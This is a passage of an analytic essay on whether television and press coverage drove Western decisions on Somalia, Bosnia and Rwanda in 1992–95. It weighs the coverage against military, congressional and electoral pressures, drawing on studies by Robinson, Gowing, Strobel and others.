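The limited coverage in November followed the same pattern as the summer's. Kassebaum, Simon and a third senator called for further action at a press conference on 9 November. A congressional delegation led by John Lewis visited Somalia and spoke to reporters on 18 November, and the networks ran long reports that day and on 21 November.

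Robinson found that coverage grew much larger after the decision to send troops and mostly supported it. Reporters encouraged sympathy for the Somalis and focused more on what the troops could achieve than on what might go wrong. Richard Boucher, a State Department spokesman, said that this left officials with less arguing to do. The three networks' star presenters were already in Somalia when the Marines came ashore. Camera lights gave away the Marines' positions and interfered with their night-vision equipment. According to McSweeney, the share of Americans following Somalia closely rose from 30 per cent in the autumn to 90 per cent by January, and between 66 and 84 per cent approved of the deployment.

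### What may have moved Bush instead

By November the airlift was getting food into Somalia but often not to the people who needed it, because gangs looted the convoys. The UN had sent 500 Pakistani peacekeepers to Mogadishu. Mohammed Farah Aideed, the city's most powerful warlord, demanded that they leave, and on 12 November they came under fire.

The American military had spent months arguing against sending troops. In August the Joint Staff, the officers who plan for the Joint Chiefs, warned against committing resources to a "no-win situation". But by November the generals feared that the UN force would collapse, that American troops would have to rescue it, and that Washington would then be responsible for a country at war. On 20 or 21 November (accounts differ) their representative surprised a meeting of senior officials by saying that American combat troops could do the job. According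 to Poole, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reluctantly concluded that only a large intervention would work. Bush agreed to send troops within days.

The military's change of mind, not television coverage, explains the size of the operation. CNAS notes that Congress had been discussing a force of about 2,000 that autumn, and that the Pentagon's plan shocked even supporters of intervention. A president who only wanted to quiet his critics could have sent far fewer troops. The generals wanted a force strong enough to subdue the gangs, so that it could hand over to the UN and leave.

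Domestic politics may have mattered too. *Sources of Humanitarian Intervention* (Western, 2002) argues that neither the CNN effect nor moral outrage moved the administration. It emphasises Clinton's success in portraying Bush as uncaring and a judgement that Somalia would be easier than Bosnia. Clinton's criticism fits August well, because the White House announced the airlift on the eve of the Republican convention. It fits November less well, because Bush had already lost the election. He may still have cared about his reputation, since Scowcroft, his national security adviser, described him as sensitive about his legacy. Bush and Powell may also have expected Clinton to intervene somewhere and preferred that it be Somalia. But Bush could no longer lose votes over the famine, which makes a strong effect even less likely.

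Bush gave a practical explanation in his address of 4 December, which the Miller Center reproduces. He presented the troops as part of a coalition to "get the food through". Later he also mentioned Congress's views on the need for urgent action.

Poole's history is the main expert account that contradicts the timing evidence. He writes that graphic media accounts of starvation "drove policy" between the airlift and the troop decision. He worked mainly from Joint Staff files and interviews, which are good evidence of what officers believed was driving the politicians. But the networks hardly covered Somalia for most of that period, so his account of the military's reasoning is more convincing than his account of the pressure on the president.

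### Could the summer's pictures have mattered in November?

Three weeks may be too short a period to examine. The networks gave Somalia 55 minutes of coverage between mid-August and mid-September, all before the decision to send troops. The government's own announcement had prompted this coverage, but the coverage could still have committed Bush to a cause he would otherwise have dropped. Once millions of viewers had seen American planes delivering food, he might have felt unable to let the effort fail.

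The objection is reasonable, and counting stories cannot refute it. However, if those pictures had created lasting pressure, that pressure should have been visible in September and October, when the airlift was already in difficulty. Instead, the networks stopped covering the subject and fewer than a third of Americans followed it closely. The airlift itself is a more likely link between August and the November decision to send troops. Robinson thinks the administration's existing commitment to Somalia probably had a far greater effect than the coverage. Frank Wisner, a senior State Department official, told colleagues in November that Somalia was America's problem partly because of what America had already done there. If coverage helped bring about the airlift, it contributed indirectly to the troop decision, but the August evidence supports only a modest contribution.

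Bush recalled that television pictures led him to ask Powell and Cheney for action. That would be a weak effect, and it is plausible, since the networks ran four full stories on Somalia between 9 and 24 November. According to *The Western Media and Africa*, Eagleburger said that television had "a great deal to do with" Bush's decision. Powell also remembered Bush wanting something done, but insisted that the president had been reluctant to send American soldiers.

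Robinson's doubt about the influence of a few reports is less convincing here than usual. The biggest obstacle to intervention was the military's opposition, which disappeared within days of Bush's conversation with Powell. That left unusual room for a president's personal feelings to matter. Bush's request may even have encouraged the generals to reconsider, although the danger to the UN force also gave them reason to. On this evidence, television may well have helped prompt Bush to ask what could be done, but the generals reached their answer by considering the peacekeepers, the militias and how to withdraw.

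In his 1999 review, Robinson also objects that Livingston and Eachus assumed coverage had influenced the White House and so did not allow that something else might have caused the intervention. Mermin's calendar has the same limitation, because it shows who drew reporters to Somalia but not how much their stories mattered to the president.

### The pictures from Mogadishu

The intervention greatly reduced starvation, and in May 1993 the American-led force handed over to the UN. Several thousand Americans stayed, including a combat force for emergencies. On 5 June Aideed's men killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, and the UN set out to arrest those responsible. American special forces joined the hunt for Aideed in late August. On 3 October they raided a meeting of his senior officers in Mogadishu, and 18 American soldiers died in the battle that followed.

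Over the next two days Americans saw a jeering crowd drag a dead soldier through the streets, and a captured pilot, Michael Durant, answering his captors' questions. American news organisations had already withdrawn their correspondents from the city. Sharkey's *When Pictures Drive Foreign Policy* reports that Paul Watson of the *Toronto Star* took the best-known photograph and Somali stringers shot the video. One of the stringers, Issa Mohammed, had been a driver and assistant for Reuters, which gave him a camera when it pulled out its staff.

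On 7 October President Clinton announced that all American troops would leave by 31 March 1994. People often cite this as the classic example of the impediment effect, and the case that coverage drove the withdrawal at first appears much stronger than the case that it drove the intervention. The pictures were widely shown before the announcement. Thousands of people called Congress demanding withdrawal, and members mentioned both the pictures and the calls in their speeches. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, said that the photographs had made the president very angry and given "a new urgency" to efforts to clarify policy.

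But the administration was already looking for a way out. Strobel reports that it was planning to extract the troops by September, and that Secretary of State Warren Christopher told the UN Secretary-General so a few days before the pictures appeared. Poole says that Les Aspin, Cheney's successor as Secretary of Defense, was speaking of an "exit strategy". On 30 September, his last day as chairman, Powell advised Clinton to withdraw all American and UN troops. But Poole says that Washington adjusted the policy so subtly that commanders in Somalia could not act on the changes and kept hunting Aideed.

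Public support had been conditional from the start. In a December 1992 Gallup poll cited by McSweeney, 59 per cent of respondents wanted to limit the American role to humanitarian relief. In May 1993 Congressman Douglas Bereuter told a hearing that Americans expected the troops to come home now that food could move safely. Strobel found that support in the polls had begun to fall well before October. After the battle, more than half of respondents disapproved of Clinton's handling of Somalia, but those polls can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the 18 deaths.

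Comparing October with August suggests that the pictures had somewhat more influence. When militiamen ambushed American troops in August, Powell dropped his opposition to sending special forces, and the administration escalated. In October, after casualties that Americans could see, it set a date for leaving. But the October losses were also far heavier, and by then many officials no longer believed the hunt for Aideed was worth continuing, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from seeing the casualties.

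The pictures also did not force Clinton to withdraw. Graybill notes that the administration considered massive retaliation, which would have been an equally natural response to public anger. Dee Dee Myers, Clinton's press secretary, said the administration decided that pursuing Aideed "wasn't worth a lot of American lives". The callers wanted an immediate withdrawal, but Clinton argued in his address for staying "a short while longer" so that others could take over (Los Angeles Times, 1993). He quoted Powell in support, a week after Powell had privately advised him to pull out.

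Coverage probably sped up the withdrawal and forced Clinton to announce a date for it, but it is much less likely to have created the wish to leave. Strobel thinks the pictures did such damage because the administration had let a relief mission become an attempt to rebuild the country without telling Congress or the public what that would involve, or preparing them for American deaths in a manhunt.

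Officials nevertheless had reason to emphasise the power of television. On 20 October Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the UN, told a Senate committee that graphic images increased the pressure to intervene in a crisis and to leave when things went wrong. She was partly right, but Johanna Neuman, a journalist writing a book on television and war, told Sharkey that policymakers were too quick to blame pictures for failures of leadership. The pictures could not explain why American soldiers were still hunting Aideed while their government was planning to leave.

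## Bosnia 1992–1995: three years of coverage and a late decision to use air power

War broke out in Bosnia in April 1992, eight months before American troops landed in Somalia, and lasted until late 1995. As Yugoslavia broke up, Bosnian Serb forces besieged the capital, Sarajevo, and drove Muslims from much of the country by shelling and murder. The UN sent peacekeepers to escort aid convoys, not to stop the fighting. Reporters in Sarajevo had satellite dishes, so viewers abroad could see the results of a massacre within hours. Yet NATO did not begin a sustained bombing campaign until 30 August 1995.

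Governments waited three years to begin the air campaign in Bosnia, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that terrible pictures force governments to fight. But they did respond to the coverage in other ways, and they began the campaign within weeks of some of the most critical reporting of the war.

### The prison camps

On 2 August 1992 the New York newspaper *Newsday* published Roy Gutman's report on camps where Bosnian Serbs were killing prisoners. Four days later the British broadcaster ITN showed film from two of the camps, Omarska and Trnopolje, with emaciated men behind barbed wire.

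Governments reacted almost at once. Gowing's *Real Time Television Coverage of Armed Conflicts and Diplomatic Crises* (1994) describes how the British Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, put off his holiday to hold an emergency meeting the next day. President Bush promised not to rest until outsiders had access to every camp. At a conference in London later that month, the Bosnian Serb leader, Radovan Karadzic, agreed to close the camps. Omarska soon shut, but the Serbs executed more prisoners first. Most of the other camps emptied over the following months.

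But no government intervened with force. Bush and his advisers had already concluded that intervening would take thousands of troops, who might be stuck in Bosnia for years. Lawrence Eagleburger told Strobel that the camp stories "made us damn uncomfortable" but that nothing in the press was going to change the policy. Warren Zimmermann, the last American ambassador to Yugoslavia, thought that even round-the-clock television coverage of atrocities would have made no difference.

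The camps are still good evidence that pictures matter, because some governments and journalists had reports of them before the pictures appeared, and those reports did not lead to action. John Fox, of the State Department's policy planning staff, said that Washington had credible and verified reports of the camps by June or July. The UN refugee agency said that it had circulated a memorandum on four camps to the Red Cross and other organisations on 3 July, and had sent details of Omarska to more than 4,300 journalists, diplomats and aid organisations on 27 July. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had reported claims of concentration camps on 24 June.

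In most crises nobody can separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of the event. Here the pictures appeared weeks after the event, which makes the two effects easier to separate, though not perfectly, because the earlier information was incomplete. Key Foreign Office officials denied seeing the refugee agency's memorandum, and Eagleburger denied any American cover-up. The film may have mattered mainly as proof. Even so, Thierry Germond of the Red Cross said that governments would not have put the prisoners at the top of their agenda without it. The film clearly helped set the agenda, and it probably saved lives. But the Red Cross moved many of the survivors abroad, and some of its officials believed that this helped the Serbs clear Muslims from the area, a consequence few viewers can have foreseen.

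### A hundred interviews and many gestures

Nik Gowing, diplomatic editor of ITN's *Channel 4 News*, took four months away from reporting in 1994 to study television's effect on foreign policy. He interviewed more than 100 politicians, officials and military officers in Europe and the United States. In *Instant pictures, instant policy*, a newspaper version of the study, Gowing (1994) says he believed that pictures drove policy until the interviews changed his mind.

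Officials told him that they had learned to look active while keeping to a cautious policy that committed them to little. One British official called the results "pseudo decisions for pseudo action". At private meetings, foreign ministers asked one another whether they had to be seen to respond to the latest pictures or could wait for the fuss to fade.

The best-known gesture was the evacuation of Irma Hadzimuratovic, a five-year-old wounded by a mortar in Sarajevo on 30 July 1993. Reuters gave the attack three lines. Eight days later her doctor walked into the BBC's office and asked for help, and the BBC's report made her the story of the week. John Major organised an airlift for Irma and 40 others. Some 400 people were already waiting on a UN evacuation list, and UN officials accused Britain of choosing patients for political reasons. The publicity also brought the refugee agency offers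 of 1,800 hospital beds around the world. A gesture could therefore do a good deal for the people it reached, though it did nothing to stop the mortar attacks.

According to Robinson's overview for E-International Relations, Gowing found that coverage rarely affected the decision to intervene. It affected tactical decisions more often, and most often it led to cosmetic measures such as flying out a few injured children.

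Gowing also found that coverage usually reached leaders indirectly. Few British ministers had time to watch the news, so they heard about it from their families, staff, members of parliament and, above all, newspaper columnists. This is one reason to count newspaper articles as well as minutes of television.

Coverage could even make it easier to do nothing. In April 1993 British soldiers with a camera crew found the burned bodies of Muslims whom Croats had massacred in the village of Ahmici. Ministers had known for months about Croat attacks, but most reporting had blamed only the Serbs. A senior Downing Street official told Gowing that pictures which complicated the story made it easier to reject air strikes. The reports encouraged much sympathy for the victims, but there was no longer one obvious side to bomb.

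Interviews like these are much better evidence of how officials handled coverage than of what they would have done without it. Strobel, who conducted nearly 100 interviews of his own, acknowledged that officials have an obvious reason to deny that television controls them. None of his interviewees named a case in which television had forced them to change a strongly held or well-explained policy. Many of Gowing's sources spoke anonymously, so readers can't compare their accounts with what they did at the time. Robinson adds that Gowing thought coverage could very occasionally change a government's overall strategy, but never defined "strategy" clearly enough to show whether it included a decision to intervene.

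Still, some of the testimony is more credible because it embarrasses the people who gave it. One official called his own government's decisions fake, which he is unlikely to have done if he wanted to make it look wise. His account also fits how governments acted in public, condemning atrocities for years without trying to end the war.

### Srebrenica and Gorazde as safe areas

The creation of the safe areas is the best evidence that television influenced more than symbolic gestures. In early 1993 Serb forces surrounded Srebrenica, a town in eastern Bosnia full of Muslim refugees. General Philippe Morillon, the French commander of the UN force in Bosnia, went there against the wishes of UN headquarters and promised not to abandon the people there. Tony Birtley, a freelance television journalist, reached the town on a Bosnian army helicopter and smuggled out film of hunger and squalor.

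The five permanent members of the Security Council did not want to declare Srebrenica a safe area, and UN commanders said they couldn't defend one. But Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador, led a group of smaller states that insisted on it. These states relied heavily on television for information about Bosnia that the large powers could get from their embassies, armies and spies. On 16 April the Council passed Resolution 819, which made the town a safe area. The British ambassador, Sir David Hannay, said the pictures had "tipped the resistance".

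Gowing credits Birtley and Morillon with saving Srebrenica, but his own account of the negotiations weakens the claim. UN officers were meeting the Serb and Bosnian commanders at Sarajevo airport when the text of the resolution arrived. They ignored it because it did not fit the ceasefire they were working out. That ceasefire, agreed on 18 April, is what stopped the fighting around the town. The pictures influenced the Council's declarations far more than anyone's willingness to defend the town. Arria later said he had not known he was helping to create "a trap".

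A year later the Serbs attacked Gorazde, another safe area, when no television crew was inside. Gowing lists it among the places that coverage failed to save, and one UN official told him that live pictures would have led to a tougher response. But aid workers and amateur radio operators sent out alarming reports, which added to the pressure on the UN and NATO to use force. Many of the reports were exaggerated, and UN officials afterwards put Bosnian casualties closer to 200 than to 2,000. NATO aircraft bombed Serb positions near the town on 10 and 11 April, their first attacks on ground targets, and later that month the UN and NATO declared a 20-kilometre exclusion zone around it. Frightening news could apparently create pressure without film, at least once governments had promised to protect a place.

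Smaller decisions were easier to influence. In November 1993 UN officers in Bosnia watched a BBC film about the Croat siege of Mostar, a city that few reporters could reach. Eight days later a UN team entered Mostar at great risk, and within about another month the UN had brought in a field hospital, which burned down soon afterwards. A single film could be enough because the officers were already in Bosnia and could act without a vote.

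### The market, February 1994

On 5 February 1994 a mortar shell killed 68 people in a Sarajevo market. Television showed severed limbs, headless bodies and corpses loaded onto trucks. Four days later NATO told the Bosnian Serbs to withdraw their heavy weapons from around the city or face air strikes, and they mostly complied. The Clinton administration had until then avoided taking a leading part in the war, so the television coverage appeared to have caused the change in policy.

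But the change had begun before the shell landed. France had been pressing the Americans since December, and Hurd had visited Washington the week before to add to the pressure. According to Strobel, Secretary of State Warren Christopher had presented his colleagues with a plan for a more aggressive policy days earlier, because quarrels over Bosnia were damaging NATO. One senior official was in a meeting about the plan when the shell hit, and worried that people would think the massacre had prompted the plan.

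Hurd condemned the attack on the basis of radio and news agency reports, before he had seen any film of it. Gallup found Americans divided on air strikes, with 48 per cent in favour and 43 per cent against. Within three days, heavy snow and a figure skating scandal had pushed Bosnia off American television.

The pictures probably sped up the decision. Strobel concludes that they compressed into a few days an internal debate that might have lasted months, a strong example of the accelerant effect. Graham Allison, then an assistant secretary of defence, doubted that American policy would have changed at all if the same number of people had died without pictures. Gowing's comparison with Srebrenica seems to support him. Serb shells killed 56 people there in April 1993, nobody filmed it, and no dramatic response followed. But at that time NATO also had no plan for air strikes and France was not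 yet demanding them, so the missing pictures are only one of several differences between the two cases.

Television may still have mattered even though NATO already had a plan. NATO had drawn it up the previous summer, when Serb forces were tightening their grip on Sarajevo and reporters were demanding action. A high-ranking officer told Gowing that television had "wound up" the idea of air strikes. No strikes followed that summer, but the plan remained and the aircraft moved to bases in Italy. The coverage that summer may therefore have led to preparations that made a quick response possible six months later. Looking only at the timing of events in February 1994 would make those preparations appear to be evidence that television had not mattered.

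### The fall of Srebrenica, July 1995

Serb forces captured Srebrenica on 11 July 1995 and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys over the following days. The first news reports were mostly about the women and children the Serb forces had expelled. On 23 July the United States and its allies threatened air strikes to protect Gorazde.

The fall of Srebrenica in July 1995 is the main case in which Robinson finds that coverage influenced a decision to use force. From 11 to 18 July the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* together ran about eight articles a day on the crisis, ten times as many as they had run on Somalia before Bush sent troops there. The CBS evening news led with the town's fall every night from 11 to 14 July. Reporters encouraged sympathy for the refugees and criticised Western policy in phrases such as "one humiliation after another". Meanwhile the Clinton administration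 was still debating whether to answer an attack on another safe area with force. Robinson's model predicts media influence when policy is undecided and coverage is sympathetic to victims and critical of the government, as it was here.

Robinson then compared this result with accounts by Richard Holbrooke, the American diplomat who later negotiated the peace, and the political scientist Susan Woodward. Both mention the effect of the coverage. He concluded that the coverage was likely a key factor in the decision to defend Gorazde.

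The case for a CNN effect is stronger in Bosnia than in Somalia in every respect that Robinson measured. Coverage came before the policy change, there was a lot of it, and it was hostile to the government that changed course. But the fall of Srebrenica would have alarmed the administration even with little press coverage, because the UN had promised to protect the town and failed. Generals and diplomats could see for themselves that Gorazde might be next.

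The threat also covered only part of the suffering shown on television. It excluded Zepa, a smaller safe area that was already under attack and fell two days later. If leaders had been responding mainly to public sympathy, they might have tried to help the people in the most immediate danger. They chose instead to defend a town they thought they could still hold, which suggests that military calculations limited any effect the coverage had.

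### What else was pushing Clinton

As Robinson accepts, the usual explanation of American policy that summer is that the UN mission was about to collapse. In late May NATO had bombed the Bosnian Serbs, who responded by taking peacekeepers hostage. When Strobel visited the Pentagon on 31 May, officials were already having to explain an apparent change of policy. Reporters were hurrying back to Sarajevo because of the bombing and the possibility that American troops would go in to rescue peacekeepers. Washington was therefore worried about the danger to the mission six weeks before Srebrenica fell, and at that stage the coverage was a response to that danger.

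Clinton had promised that American troops would help evacuate the peacekeepers if the mission failed, which made inaction much riskier than it had been in 1992. If the Serbs overran more safe areas and the Europeans withdrew, he might have to send thousands of soldiers into a war to cover the retreat. Air strikes offered a way to avoid that.

Congress added to the pressure. On 26 July, the Senate voted by 69 to 29 to end the American arms embargo on Bosnia, which had hurt the Muslim-led government more than the Serbs. The vote came three days after the threat over Gorazde but had been expected. Clinton feared that ending the embargo would lead Britain and France to withdraw their peacekeepers, and that he would then have to keep his promise. The bill's chief sponsor, Bob Dole, hoped to run against Clinton in 1996. The encyclopedia American Foreign Relations concludes that Clinton acted to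 remove a burden on his foreign policy and a threat to his political prospects.

Congress and the election weren't entirely separate from the coverage, though. Gowing's interviewees said news affected presidents mainly through legislators and columnists. If pictures of refugees helped Dole win votes in the Senate, then coverage influenced Clinton partly through them. We can't tell from article counts how many senators would have voted the same way without the coverage.

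Croatia's offensive cannot explain the threat made on 23 July, because it did not begin until 4 August. The Croatian army attacked the Serbs who had held part of Croatia since 1991 and defeated them within days. The offensive helps explain why a bombing campaign looked more promising at the end of August, when the Serbs were losing ground and a settlement seemed possible.

The danger to the UN mission and the promise to evacuate it together gave Clinton enough reason to change his policy. Coverage of Srebrenica probably made the change more urgent and gave the officials who wanted force a better argument. It may have been decisive, since the administration was split and small pressures can matter more when a decision is close. But the evidence is also consistent with the possibility that the same threat would have come a week or two later, or even on the same day, if the coverage had been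 much more muted.

### The second market shelling

On 28 August 1995 a shell struck the Sarajevo market again and killed 43 people. NATO began bombing the Bosnian Serbs two days later. The pictures probably mattered less than they had in 1994, although the sequence looks even more like cause and effect.

A few weeks earlier NATO had extended its threat over Gorazde to the other remaining safe areas, including Sarajevo. Michael McCurry, the White House spokesman, told Strobel that this pledge drove the bombing, because ignoring the attack would have left NATO with no credibility. He thought the film had less impact than in 1994 because people had seen such scenes before. The pledge was public and came before the shelling, which supports his account, though a spokesman would naturally prefer a principled explanation. According to a review in Times Higher Education, Gowing later took the view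 that the pictures of both attacks may have speeded up the response, but that governments had already decided on the policy changes behind it.

The July coverage may still have indirectly influenced the August bombing. If the coverage helped produce the threat over Gorazde, and NATO then widened that threat, it contributed to the promise that NATO felt obliged to keep.

### Air power but not ground troops

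Robinson compared the July decision with Somalia and with Kosovo in 1999, and suggested that coverage can prompt a government to use air power in a humanitarian crisis but not to deploy ground troops. The obvious reason is fear of casualties, since a president under pressure to act can order air strikes at fairly low risk to American lives.

The proposal is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The claim about air power rests on one case, which was a threat rather than an attack. Robinson's later overview uses the bombing campaign of August 1995 as its Bosnian example, although McCurry and Gowing both trace that campaign to earlier decisions. One case can show that media influence on the use of force is possible, but not how often it happens or how large it is. Robinson asked for further tests.

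Somalia isn't evidence that media pressure fails to make governments send ground troops, because there was hardly any coverage in the weeks before Bush decided to send them. That leaves Kosovo, where the administration was considering ground troops instead of the air strikes considered in July 1995, and where, unlike in July 1995, it had a settled policy. Either difference could explain why coverage did not change the decision.

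To separate the effect of government indecision from the effect of the type of force demanded, a researcher would need an undecided government under heavy criticism for not sending troops, or a government firmly opposed to air strikes under the same criticism. The camp pictures of August 1992 come close to the second case. The coverage was as shocking as anything in 1995, and aircraft were available, but the Bush administration was sure it did not want to fight in Bosnia and used neither aircraft nor troops. This suggests that a government with a settled policy can resist pressure for air strikes too, although Bush's advisers assumed that any intervention would end up requiring soldiers on the ground.

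## Rwanda 1994: genocide, thin coverage and a late relief operation

Soldiers and militiamen in Rwanda had been exterminating the country's Tutsi minority for four days when NATO aircraft first bombed Serb positions near Gorazde on 10 April 1994. The killing lasted about a hundred days, and neither the United States nor the United Nations sent a force in time to stop it. In July, after the killers had lost the war and about a million people had fled to Zaire, President Clinton quickly ordered an airlift for the refugees.

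Graybill began *CNN Made Me Do (Not Do) It* expecting to confirm a popular explanation for why Bush sent troops to Somalia and Clinton stayed out of Rwanda, but gave it up after comparing the coverage. According to this explanation, Bush acted because television showed starving Somalis, and Clinton didn't because hardly anyone filmed the Rwandan massacres. The timing of the coverage contradicts the claim about Somalia. The claim about Rwanda is harder to judge, because there was a good deal of coverage, but much of it came too late or described a different kind of war.

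### The killing and the coverage side by side

In 1993 Rwanda's Hutu-led government signed a peace accord with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army. The UN sent peacekeepers under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire, to oversee it. On 6 April 1994 unknown attackers shot down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Hutu extremists who opposed sharing power began killing Tutsi and moderate Hutu that night. The RPF went back to war, and its victory in July ended the genocide.

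Thompson (2007), in *The Media and the Rwanda Genocide*, collected accounts of what the press had done, written by reporters, scholars and Dallaire. One contributor, the political scientist Alan Kuperman, estimates that the killers murdered about 500,000 Tutsi, some 80 per cent of those in the country. Others put the total death toll at 800,000 to a million. According to the journalist Linda Melvern, the vast majority died in the first six weeks. The table draws on Thompson's collection and on Graybill.

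| Period in 1994 | Events in Rwanda | Foreign coverage | Foreign decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6 April | Peace accord stalls | Almost none | About 2,500 UN peacekeepers in place |
| 6 to 17 April | Massacres begin in Kigali, the capital, and spread | A burst, much of it about the evacuation of foreigners | Western troops collect foreigners and leave |
| 18 April to early May | Killing reaches its peak | A trough, with very few reporters in the country | Security Council votes to cut the UN force to 270 |
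| Mid-May to June | Killing continues as the RPF advances | More reports, as journalists arrive from South Africa | France sends troops to the south-west in June |
| July and August | RPF wins; Hutu refugees flee to Zaire and cholera breaks out | The largest surge, mostly about the refugees | Clinton announces a relief operation on 22 July |

American television gave the start of the genocide little coverage. A 1999 study by Livingston and Eachus found that on 7 April ABC gave the plane crash 20 seconds, CBS and NBC gave it 15 each, and no story ran longer than two minutes until 11 April. The study also found that refugees took up almost half of ABC's coverage of Rwanda in 1994 and nearly 70 per cent of CNN's. Yet, as Graybill points out, at least five times as many people died in the genocide as in the refugee camps.

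Newspapers published much more. The *New York Times* ran about 144 articles on Rwanda during the hundred days, but put the story on its front page only eleven times. In Thompson's collection, Anne Chaon, a reporter for the French news agency AFP, compares coverage of Rwanda and Bosnia. In April, six leading American newspapers ran twice as many articles on Bosnia as on Rwanda. Over the whole of 1994, *Le Monde* published 1,665 pieces on Bosnia and 576 on Rwanda, and most of those on Rwanda were short items, largely from news agencies.

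Newspaper readers had a fair chance of learning that something terrible was happening in Rwanda, but television viewers would have heard much more about the refugees, many of whom had fled with the men who organised the killing.

### Why the coverage fell as the killing peaked

Only two foreign journalists were in Rwanda on 6 April. Within a week, Dallaire recalls, more than 200 were waiting in Nairobi, and he flew groups of them in for a few days at a time. But many had come to cover the evacuation. A French television correspondent had strict orders to film the rescue of French citizens and then leave. A photographer overheard American correspondents in a Kigali hotel discussing their editors' orders to come home because Rwanda was too dangerous and too few people were interested.

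Militiamen at roadblocks were looking for two French radio reporters, whose broadcasts they could understand, and meant to kill them. Sending out pictures was slow because nobody set up a satellite link in Kigali until late May. Dallaire had his soldiers carry videotapes through the fighting so that the tapes could reach Uganda and then Nairobi.

South Africa held its first multiracial election at the end of April. Richard Dowden, then Africa editor of the *Independent*, was packing for Johannesburg when Habyarimana's plane came down, and he and his foreign editor agreed he should still go. South Africa had 2,500 accredited journalists in early May. According to Melvern, Rwanda never had more than 15 during the genocide, although her figure can't include the reporters who came for the evacuation or with the French in June.

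These conditions explain why so little of the killing was filmed. On 18 April the British cameraman Nick Hughes, on the top floor of a school, filmed men beating two women to death on a Kigali street. It is one of the few known recordings of a murder during the genocide. There were many photographs of the dead, but editors did not always want them. A month after returning to Paris, Patrick Robert of the Sygma agency had sold almost none of his. More photographers would not have added much to the coverage if editors were turning down the pictures already available.

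### Taking genocide for civil war

Reporters also misunderstood what they saw. In a report for the International Press Institute (2000), Kuperman identified four errors in the first weeks:

- They mistook the genocide for a renewal of the civil war. On 11 April an editorial in the London *Times* asked which parties were supposed to cease fire against whom.
- They reported that the violence was easing when it was increasing. *Le Monde* described a strange calm in central Kigali in the middle of April.
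- They gave death tolls that were far too low. On 18 April the *New York Times* was still repeating an estimate of 20,000, which Kuperman thinks was about a tenth of the true number.
- They wrote almost entirely about Kigali, where 4 per cent of the population lived. The first report of a large massacre elsewhere appeared on 16 April.

On 18 April *Le Monde* stopped its daily coverage for four days and the *Guardian* for seven. Kuperman dates the peak of the slaughter to about the same time. A week later, when some 250,000 people were dead, the *New York Times* reported what looked like a methodical killing of Tutsi across the countryside.

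Kuperman offers partial excuses. There really was a civil war, the RPF was winning it, and its soldiers were taking revenge on some suspected Hutu extremists. He adds that no human rights group suggested the possibility of genocide until 19 April.

Some early reports were accurate, however. On 11 April Jean-Philippe Ceppi reported a massacre at a Kigali church in the French newspaper *Libération* and used the word "genocide". He later told Melvern that everyone in Kigali had been using the word when he arrived three days earlier. Roger Winter, director of the US Committee for Refugees, wrote an article explaining that extremists were using ethnic hatred to keep power. The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* rejected it, and a Toronto newspaper published it on 14 April. Someone who already understood Rwanda could have recognised that these reports were accurate, but an editor in London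 or Washington had little reason to trust them over the others.

Journalists were also reluctant to use the word "genocide" on their own authority. AFP first used it on 20 April, quoting Human Rights Watch, and for weeks used it only when quoting someone. Governments avoided the word because they feared that a finding of genocide would oblige them to act. This resembles indexing, and it kept a plain description of the crime out of many early reports. *An invisible genocide* (2011), a review of the academic literature, lists this uncritical approach to government statements among the causes of the bad reporting, along with racism, commercial pressure and the shortage of images.

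Instead of "genocide", reports usually used some version of "tribal violence". On 15 April the *New York Times* described Rwanda as a failed state in an "uncontrollable spasm of lawlessness and terror". This is an example of distance framing, which later studies also found in other American coverage. *Framing Tragedy* (Young, 2026) examined the words of American network reporters and presenters and found that they made Rwanda seem racially alien and exotic. Melissa Wall's study of 38 reports in three American news magazines, written for Thompson's collection, found that 74 per cent of portrayals of Rwandans showed them as passive, while 75 per cent of portrayals of outsiders showed them solving problems.

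### No to troops, yes to an airlift

Dallaire cabled UN headquarters on 8 April that the killers were carrying out a planned and organised campaign of terror. He wanted about 5,000 armed and trained troops and believed they could stop the killing from spreading. Ten Belgian peacekeepers had already died, and Belgium withdrew its contingent soon afterwards.

Melvern obtained a leaked 155-page account of the Security Council's private meetings. On 12 April Britain and the United States made clear they preferred to withdraw all but a token force. Sir David Hannay, the British ambassador, mentioned reinforcement as an option but warned it could lead to another Somalia. The Council did not discuss Dallaire's proposal in those first weeks. On 21 April it voted to cut his force.

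On 29 April the Council's president, Colin Keating of New Zealand, proposed a statement calling the killing genocide. Hannay said that the Council would become a "laughing stock" if it used the word and then did nothing. The United States and China also objected. Keating threatened to propose a formal resolution, which would have forced each country to vote in public. His opponents then accepted a compromise that quoted the legal definition of genocide but left out the word itself.

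In this small but useful test of publicity, the threat of exposure got Keating a stronger statement within a day but did not get Dallaire any soldiers.

In Washington, the senators who wanted action failed to persuade the White House. On 13 May, Paul Simon, who had campaigned with Nancy Kassebaum over Somalia, and a Republican colleague, James Jeffords, asked the White House to support sending UN troops. According to Graybill, Clinton took 27 days to reply. Nine members of the House subcommittee on Africa asked for an active American role but ruled out American troops. Bob Dole, who pressed Clinton hard over Bosnia a year later, said that the United States had no national interest in Rwanda.

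In mid-July, about a million Hutu crossed into Zaire, many of them to Goma, where cholera broke out. On 22 July Clinton announced that American forces would fly in food and supplies and help secure Kigali's airport. A senior official told Strobel that the earlier film of corpses floating down a river had not led to an intervention, but that Goma was "almost a made-to-order operation for what the US can do". He also called the environment basically benign, and Americans delivering water there were unlikely to be attacked.

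Graybill concludes that the news followed policy here too, and that the refugee stories reflected the administration's decision to do something about the camps. The timing does not clearly support her. The exodus began about a week before Clinton's announcement, and Chaon recalls reporters rushing to Goma because the story was so easy to cover. Livingston and Eachus give totals for July and August, which don't show how much of the American coverage came before 22 July. But a week of dreadful pictures followed by a cheap and popular operation fits Livingston's argument about low-risk relief. Television may well have influenced this decision, although cholera on that scale would have alarmed aid agencies and governments anyway.

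The pictures also misled viewers about who was suffering and why. Lindsey Hilsum, one of the two journalists in Rwanda when the killing began, later interviewed aid workers and editors about Goma. She concluded that the media attention helped governments promote their relief work and hide their lack of a policy on genocide, and that some of the military operations were expensive and inappropriate. Most viewers learned very little about why the refugees had left or about the killers among them who were living on foreign aid.

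### What Presidential Decision Directive 25 had settled

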